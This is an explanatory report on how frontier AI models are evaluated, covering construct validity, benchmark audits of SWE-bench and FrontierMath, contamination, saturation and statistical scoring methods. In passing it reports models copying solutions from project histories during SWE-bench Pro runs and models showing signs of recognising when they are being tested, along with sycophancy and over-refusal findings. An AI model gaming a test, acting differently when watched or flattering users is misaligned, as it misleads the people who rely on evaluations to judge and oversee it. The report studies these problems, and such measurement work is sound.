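# Evaluating highly capable AI systems: good practice and performance measures

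## What an evaluation measures and what makes it valid

An evaluation of an AI model is a procedure for finding out what the model can do or how it behaves. The tester gives the model a set of tasks under stated conditions, scores the results and analyses the scores. Most evaluations now concern large language models, which take in text and produce text, code or commands for other software. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. To compare models, testers often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An item is one question or task, and a trial is one attempt at an item.

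Evaluation scores are easier to produce than to interpret. If a model answers 90% of a set of physics questions correctly, we still need further evidence to conclude that it can do physics or would be useful to a physicist. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) argues that people who evaluate AI should learn from the methods social scientists use to deal with it.

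### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI mainly wanted to find out how far the model lagged behind the best American ones (CAISI, 2026).

"Capability" is too vague to test, so CAISI narrowed it to five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This choice defines the construct, which is the ability or tendency that a tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Wallach and colleagues separate this step from building the test so that people who are not machine-learning researchers can join the debate about what the word should cover. CAISI's domains leave out medicine and law, for instance, and a health ministry might have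 chosen different ones.

CAISI took its test items from nine benchmarks. Two were held-out tests, whose items testers keep from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract reasoning puzzles, and the other was PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line programs in a different programming language. CAISI committed to the whole suite in advance instead of picking benchmarks by their results.

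CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings and the longest reasoning mode, and checked the installation by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. Some of the tasks require an agent, a model that acts in a loop and uses tools until it has finished. For these tasks, CAISI put every model in the same scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and the loop, and capped the amount of text each could process. These choices affect the scores. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, which it attributes to likely differences in prompts, scaffold and text limit.

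Tasks were mostly scored as solved or not solved. The table gives three of the models' percentage scores on six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software repair | 74 | 79 | 81 |
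| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | abstract reasoning (held out) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs (held out) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | breaking into computer systems | 32 | 46 | 71 |

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a form of item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each student's ability and each exam question's difficulty. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, item *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the item is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The fit finds the values of θ and δ that best account for all the successes and failures, weighting the five domains equally. CAISI reports capability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given item. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and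 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27, so Claude had about three times the odds of solving any given item.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier because it performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests, on benchmarks it chose itself, implied a lag of about two months. Both figures could have been calculated honestly. The model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics but fell well behind on both held-out tests. One possible reason is that public test items were in its training data. However, the model did equally badly on the cybersecurity benchmark, which CAISI built from an existing university platform and does not list as held out, so it may simply be weaker at that kind of work.

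### The kinds of property

CAISI was measuring capability, which is what a model can do when the tester has set it up to do its best. For example, the cybersecurity benchmark consists of 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them. Finding the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it takes skill.

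Evaluations can also measure an agent's reliability, meaning how consistently it succeeds when a task is repeated or changed slightly. τ-Bench tests customer-service work by having one language model serve a customer played by another. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates on τ-Bench's retail tasks moved by up to nine percentage points when the simulated customer changed. A shop planning to use such an agent would want to know about this variation as well as the average success rate.

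A model may also be able to do something but seldom do it. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way when it is free to do otherwise. Propensity tests often measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute that found a gap of 24 percentage points in measured sycophancy between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. Testers are supposed to coax a model when they measure capability, but coaxing it towards one answer spoils a test of propensity.

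Safeguard tests measure how well the barriers developers put around a model stop it from helping with harm. In one method, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, experts break a specific criminal activity into steps and test how far the model will help with each. A model that refused every request would pass, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks and found that models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on over-refusal.

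Measuring how an AI system affects its users requires human participants. An uplift study compares what people achieve with the system and without it, for example with only an internet search engine. The outcome measure needs to be chosen carefully, because a participant may finish faster or hand in more fluent text without learning anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a study that measures only outcomes like these cannot support the claim that human capability has improved.

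### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account, with the example of a questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the questionnaire is only used to predict sweating. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because the scores might instead reflect something else, such as academic ambition. If the anxiety interpretation is right, students with higher scores should be rated as more tense by acquaintances and score higher on an established anxiety scale, while social class and career aims should have almost no relation to the scores. If all of this holds, the anxiety interpretation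 is well supported and the ambition interpretation is less plausible.

Messick drew these ideas together in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He attributes validity to the meaning people give to scores and what they do as a result, not to the test itself. Wallach and colleagues conclude that AI testers therefore have to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

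According to Messick, a score can go wrong in two ways. The test can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct. It can also measure things irrelevant to the construct, which may make it too easy or too hard. Messick's example of a test that is too easy is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well. A benchmark item that appears in a model's training data creates the same problem. A benchmark can be too hard if it requires an exact answer in free text, because a right answer in the wrong form is marked wrong. On four such benchmarks, Desai and colleagues obtained model rankings that barely agreed with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study (a correlation of 0.25, against 0.74 on ten other benchmarks). They attribute this to formatting, since HELM had shown the models worked examples and their own study had not.

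Several kinds of evidence can support an interpretation of a score. The simplest is evidence about content, meaning whether the test items cover the construct. Caban raises this question about "tool use" benchmarks that count successful calls to other software, which are easy to score automatically but may be a small part of using tools well. Caban also cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Over 60% of the relevant coverage concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication.

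Criterion evidence is agreement between a test's results and an outside outcome that people already accept, as when an employer checks an aptitude test against later job performance. AI evaluators often have no such outcome. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out criterion evidence on the grounds that no gold-standard measure exists for properties such as situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. A partial substitute is to check a cheap test against an expensive one. The AI Security Institute intends its automated tests to correlate with the results of expert probing and uplift studies, and advises against making strong claims from the automated tests alone.

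Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is divergence from tests of different ones. Desai and colleagues looked for both across 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not give enough information to know. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might an unprejudiced model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they followed rankings on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model. The wider findings need more caution. Benchmarks for "reasoning" and "knowledge" were nearly indistinguishable, but the analysis did not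 subtract the general ability that raises a strong model's score on nearly everything. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks may mean only that "safety" covers many separate things.

Different checks can also lead to different conclusions about the same benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, alongside eight others. A factor analysis, which looks for the few hidden variables that explain why scores rise and fall together, found one general factor and no separate one for the economic benchmarks. Yet several factors predicted a model's score on a withheld economic benchmark slightly better than a single factor did. This advantage also appeared for the eight other benchmarks, and it reversed under another family of prediction methods, so the evidence for a distinct "economic" ability looks weak. Zhu advises stating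 which test a claim of validity rests on. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for evidence of construct validity.

### Reliability and external validity

The reliability of a measurement is how closely repeated measurements of the same model agree. Scores can shift with the choice of tasks, the occasion, and the person or program doing the scoring. A reliable score is not necessarily valid. Caban cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Rerunning that test should give about 38% again, since an agent that takes no action has little room to vary. The score is highly reliable but worthless as a measure of skill at booking flights. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that without valid measures, even results that replicate are uninformative.

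External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. In the τ-Bench experiment, Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Recognition may not change a model's behaviour, but a tester who ignores it cannot rule that out. How well tests before release predict what happens afterwards is still an open question, according to Keller, Steed and Bergman in *Accelerating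 AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI.

### Who runs evaluations, and what rests on them

Developers run the most evaluations because they have full access to their models and can test during training, but they also have a commercial interest in the results. Independent evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR and many university groups, have less of a stake but usually less access. Governments have also set up evaluation bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, began building its team in November 2023, and CAISI does comparable work in the United States. The British institute has said that the science is too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. It sees its work as checking companies' claims and keeping government informed.

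Decisions still depend on evaluation results. The AI Security Institute tests some models before release, and aims to define in advance which results would show that a model had crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and should trigger action. Developers can use reports of successful attacks to repair their safeguards. NIST also lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation when federal agencies buy AI through USAi, a government programme.

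For law, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence behind each consequential claim. The system's provider would supply evidence of its capabilities and known limits, the organisation using it would have to show that this evidence applies in its own setting, and an assessor would examine whether the evidence supports the intended use. Strong results on one dimension could not offset a serious weakness on another through averaging. The assessor would have to justify how much evidence is enough, given how severe an error would be and whether it could be reversed, because the proposal sets no universal accuracy threshold.

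## Reviews and audits of benchmarks

Researchers check benchmarks in two ways. In a review, they study the construction of many benchmarks, usually by reading the papers that introduced them. In an audit, they search the items of a single benchmark for wrong answers, unclear questions and faulty scoring.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The review in *Measuring what Matters* started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The reviewers then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to discard papers that did not introduce a relevant benchmark, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. The reviewers checked the model's choices on 50 papers and found that it had wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

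For each paper, one expert answered a fixed list of questions about what the makers wanted to measure, where they got their items, how they scored responses and what they concluded. A second expert sorted the answers into categories.

Most papers (78.2%) defined their construct, but almost half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Many benchmark makers used convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they are easy to get. The results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only this method and another 27.0% used it in part, but the recommendations give 27.0% as the total. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a good score on AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 16.0% of papers used statistical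 tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead was due to chance.

Some of these figures are unreliable. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers and agreed on 68% of answers on average. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its construct, a yes-or-no question on which random answers would agree 50% of the time. Agreement on the sampling method was also poor.

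The reviewers made eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems written in words.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | Defines it as informal reasoning with basic arithmetic, but does not separate reading comprehension from logic |
| Measure only the construct | Calculation slips can lower scores; the makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the test |
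| Choose representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results; there are no reworded versions of questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All items are new |
| Prepare for items leaking into training data | No held-out items; models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | Large set of questions, with repeated runs and standard deviations |
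| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | Compares itself with earlier maths sets, but says little about how word problems relate to reasoning in general |

They concluded that GSM8K is generally a valid test of grade-school mathematics, and that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support.

A review of this kind can show where benchmark makers are careless, but not how wrong any given score is. A benchmark with a vague definition may still rank models correctly, and one that follows all eight recommendations may have mistakes in its answer key. Reading papers also reveals little about the patterns in models' actual scores. Desai and colleagues asked what made two benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal rank models alike. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared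 concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified looked well built by the standards of the review. Each of its 500 problems comes from a report of a fault or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the original fix, and has to write its own repair. Hidden tests then check that the repair works and breaks nothing else. Before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept only those that seemed clear and fair.

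By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems they audited.

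The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details of the original repair. In one problem, the tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for requirements missing from the description. One of these came from a repair that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics program. The description covers only one bug, but the tests check all three.

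The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 problems it reviewed (59.4%), or at least 16% of the full set of 500. If correct repairs always failed on those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The real cap is less exact, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model will sometimes guess a hidden requirement.

The number of faulty problems is also uncertain. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, had estimated it at 5–10%. They examined 40 of the problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gave 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. OpenAI examined more problems and rejected a larger share of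 them. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much an engineer should infer from a vague report. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 5–10% estimate, which would cap scores at 90–95%.

Tests can also pass repairs that a project would not accept. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed passing repairs for 95 of the 500 problems and would have rejected many of the repairs. Maintainers can reject working code because it is badly written, so a rejected repair may still have fixed the problem, but the pass rate overstates how much of a model's work the projects would use.

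### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running code and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. OpenAI also had five engineers review each suspicious task, and they found 249 broken ones, or 34.1% of the full set. Nobody checked the other 445 tasks as closely, so more of them may be broken.

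As with SWE-bench Verified, many tests were too strict or checked for things the instructions left out. Some instructions were misleading. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers identified insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks have faults that should make correct solutions fail, which would limit scores to about 75%. Yet the best score had already risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models may have guessed well on some of the faulty tasks, or some of the "broken" tasks may be passable. Some models may also have found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had already dropped the benchmark because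 some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all records later than the original report.

### Errors in a private benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. A typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has made only 12 of the problems public. In May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

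Human checking raised the share of FrontierMath problems found to have errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven.

A model gets one point on a FrontierMath problem if its answer matches the stored one and none otherwise, so a correct solution fails if the stored answer is wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after errors in the benchmark were corrected, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The errors had apparently lowered all the models' scores by similar amounts. The old version therefore identified the best model almost as well as the corrected one, but it underestimated how much research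 mathematics AI could do.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its items or their answers are in a model's training data. Developers gather much of this data from public websites, so contamination can happen unintentionally. SWE-bench Verified was at high risk of contamination. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of its problems come from Django, a popular tool for building websites, and that half of all its problems date from 2020 or earlier.

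OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem, varying its approach over 15 turns to draw out memorised content. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification code. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also claimed that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, but it did not publish scores without the memorised problems, so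 the size of the effect is unknown.

A score above the cap is another possible sign of memorisation. Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, the model must have passed about 51 of those 82 even if it solved every sound problem. It may have memorised the original repairs, or it may have been good at predicting what the projects' programmers would do. If only 5–10% of the problems are faulty, a very good programmer with no inside knowledge could reach this score.

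*Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of the system card, reports that Anthropic filtered out solutions that seemed to be memorised and recalculated the scores at a range of thresholds. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at all of them. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although the filter could miss cases where the model had learned only the name of a required function.

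Another check is to write new versions of the questions and see whether scores fall. Anthropic did this for 100 questions from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts, after finding most of the benchmark in its training data. All the models did slightly better on the new versions, so memorisation had probably not helped much. For MMMU-Pro, which uses images, Anthropic could not easily write equivalent questions, and it left the result out.

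Heavy use can distort a benchmark's results even if no items leak. Developers who keep whichever training methods raise a particular score end up with methods that suit that test. *Measuring what Matters* treats this as a form of contamination and recommends held-out items as one defence.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it can no longer separate them. Desai and colleagues measured saturation by the gap between the best model and the median model. They excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the gap, after scaling, was below 0.05.

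Faulty items make saturation harder to notice. If the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified is 84%, a model that scores 81% has almost reached it, even though the score seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Many of the model's remaining failures will be on faulty items. The two-point gap that CAISI found between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 may therefore be weak evidence of which model is better at programming.

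A saturated benchmark still provides some evidence of what models can do. The engineers who first checked SWE-bench Verified thought someone familiar with the code could solve about 90% of the problems in under an hour. Brand and Denain argue that saturation would be strong evidence that models can make small and medium-sized repairs to Python projects on their own. It would not show that models can design a new system or work from the vague requests that programmers often receive.

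When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A model would get this score by solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections explain only a small part of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible, the 2025 models had 31 sound ones to try and solved only two or three. Memorisation is also unlikely to be the main cause. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, so there is reason to treat its own models' scores with some care. However, Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, which does not have that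 access, had already scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June.

### The case for public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are attractive because anyone can download one, run it cheaply, examine the items, and compare the results with other people's. The audits support some of these claims better than others.

These audits support the case for letting outsiders inspect benchmarks. Brand and Denain could look for faults in SWE-bench Verified because the problems, tests and original fixes were all public. Almost nobody outside Epoch could have done the same for FrontierMath. But openness did not get the faults corrected quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months, and developers had repeatedly cited it in model releases, by the time OpenAI published its audit. Openness also let the answers get into training data.

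Benchmark scores from different testers can be hard to compare because testers can run the same items in different ways. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Epoch's tools at the time, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Testers also sometimes use different items. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. One solution is for a single organisation to run all the models, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, using a uniform setup. This makes the comparison fairer but does not fix flawed tasks.

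Public benchmarks are also cheap partly because their makers spent too little on checking them. SWE-bench Pro draws on programmers' existing work, including tests they wrote to check one particular change rather than to grade other people's solutions. Finding the faults later took five engineers for each of 286 tasks, or 1,430 reviews. AI agents could reduce this cost, since their findings overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of the categories they flagged. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch, which would cost more at the start.

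For now, public benchmarks are useful for tracking broad progress and spotting large differences between models. They are a poor basis for choosing between two leading models a few points apart, even ignoring chance variation, or for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Those decisions require audited items that developers have not seen. Benchmark makers can publish a few examples and hold back the rest, as Epoch does, but they then have to pay for a thorough audit themselves, because outsiders cannot check the hidden items for mistakes.

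## Statistical studies of what a score supports

Even a benchmark with no faulty items gives a slightly different score each time someone runs it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve an item on one trial and fail it on the next. The choice of items also involves luck, because a different set of equally good items might have suited the model better or worse. Whether luck in the choice of items matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude.

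### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed items of a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the items that the benchmark could have included, treating the actual items as a sample of them. A developer who wants to know whether an update raised a model's score on a particular chemistry test needs only benchmark accuracy. A university deciding whether to let students use the model for chemistry needs generalised accuracy, because students will ask questions that are not on the test.

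The average score estimates both, but with different uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has *n* items and the model attempts each one *K* times. The model has some underlying chance *p* of solving each item. Let *B* be the variance of these chances from item to item. Let *W* be the average variance between trials of the same item, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for each item and falls to zero if the model always solves it or always fails it. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For items drawn independently from a large pool, the squared standard errors are:

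- benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)
- generalised accuracy: B/n + W/(nK)

If the items are fixed, the only random variation comes from the trials, and it averages out over all *nK* of them. Generalising to other items adds the term B/n, which extra trials do not reduce.

The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for a hypothetical benchmark of 200 items with *B* = 0.10 and *W* = 0.06, and for a longer one with the same variances. These variances fit a model that scores 80%, since *B* + *W* always equals the average score times one minus the average score (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16).

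| Items | Trials per item | Total trials | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

A tester who can run 1,000 trials learns much more about generalised accuracy from 1,000 different items than from 200 items repeated five times. Tests often repeat items because good ones are scarce. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* documentation, for example, describes five attempts at each of 198 questions.

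Suppose two models score three points apart on the 200-item benchmark with five trials per item. If both have the variances above, the 95% margin of error for the difference in benchmark accuracy is about ±2.1 points, so the higher-scoring model is probably better on these items. For generalised accuracy, the margin is ±6.6 points if the two models' strengths are unrelated, so the tester has not shown that either is better at this kind of question. The margin is smaller if the same items are hard for both models, because an unusually hard selection then lowers both scores. With a correlation of 0.8 between the models' chances of success, it falls to about ±3.5 points, which is still larger than the gap. Testers should therefore compare models item by item instead of treating their scores as independent.

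Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the items' results by √n. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the study, this method gives valid margins for generalised accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who uses this method to compare two versions of a model on one fixed test could miss a real improvement.

Generalised accuracy is also narrower than its name suggests, covering only questions like those in the benchmark. The review of 445 benchmarks found that many makers choose items because they are easy to obtain. In those cases, the standard error accounts for chance in the selection but not for bias.

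### What the mixed models found

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models. A simple model of this type adds an effect for the language model and an effect for the item to get the log-odds of success on that item (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). It treats the item effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width.

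Testers can add other effects in the same way. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark based on simulated mass-casualty events, tested every model on each question under nine combinations of prompt and syntax. Its analysis allowed for differences between questions, between forms of syntax, and in how difficult a particular question was for each model, so that the nine answers to one question would not count as evidence from nine different questions.

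On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to the plain averages, with narrower margins of error. This precision depends on stronger assumptions, and the margins may be too narrow if, for instance, the item effects do not follow the assumed distribution. NIST notes that testers can check some of these assumptions, and that doing so can reveal problems with a benchmark.

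The statistical models can also separate variation between items from inconsistency on the same item. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. These language models tended to solve or fail the same penguin question repeatedly, and their performance varied more between penguin questions than between fallacy questions. Their answers were more likely to change when they repeated a fallacy question. Guessing may explain some of this, as the fallacy questions have only two possible answers.

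Someone using these models could therefore learn more by repeating a fallacy question than by repeating a penguin question. A tester who wants to measure generalised accuracy on the penguin task should use any extra budget to ask new questions.

The item effects also estimate each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. But the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Questions labelled "undergrad – hard", "grad – hard" and "expert" had almost the same median difficulty. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, success on questions labelled "expert" is poor evidence that a model can do more than undergraduate-level work.

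### Item response theory

Difficulty estimates become more useful when models have taken different tests. In the one-parameter version of item response theory, which CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, the chance that a model solves an item is:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The chance rises to 73% when its ability exceeds the difficulty by one unit, 88% by two and 95% by three. Suppose model A solves 88% of a set of items with difficulty 0, while model B solves 50% of a set with difficulty 3. A has the higher score, but its ability is about 2, compared with 3 for B. B should score about 95% on A's easier items.

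This comparison works only if the tester knows the relative difficulty of the two sets, which requires some models to have attempted items from both. The scale also has no natural zero, so adding ten to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

If every AI system has answered every item once, the one-parameter model ranks the systems in the same order as their plain scores. The two- and three-parameter models can change that order. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a number that sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability approaches the item's difficulty. Two systems with equal scores can receive different abilities because success on a sharply discriminating item counts for more. The three-parameter model adds a chance of guessing correctly. On a question with five options, even a very weak system has a 20% chance of success,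 and a system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance.

Good item estimates can reduce the number of questions a test needs. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The researchers could predict a model's performance on the full set from 1–3% of the questions. They could also use its answers to detect when a developer had changed the model without announcing it. Such a short test needs regular checking, because the questions that are hard for a new model may differ from those that were hard for the models used to build the test.

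The ability may also belong partly to the scaffold, the software around the model. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that agent tests evaluate the model and its scaffold together. A better search strategy or error recovery in the scaffold will raise the estimated ability even if the model is the same.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar model to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 component benchmarks. Many models have been tested on several of them, so Epoch can estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty without needing to test any model on all of them. This allows comparisons between old and new models after individual benchmarks have saturated.

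*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from the assumption that scores rise roughly in line with capability. They cannot do so indefinitely, because a score cannot fall below 0% or exceed 100%. The index therefore uses an S-shaped curve, as *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − benchmark difficulty))

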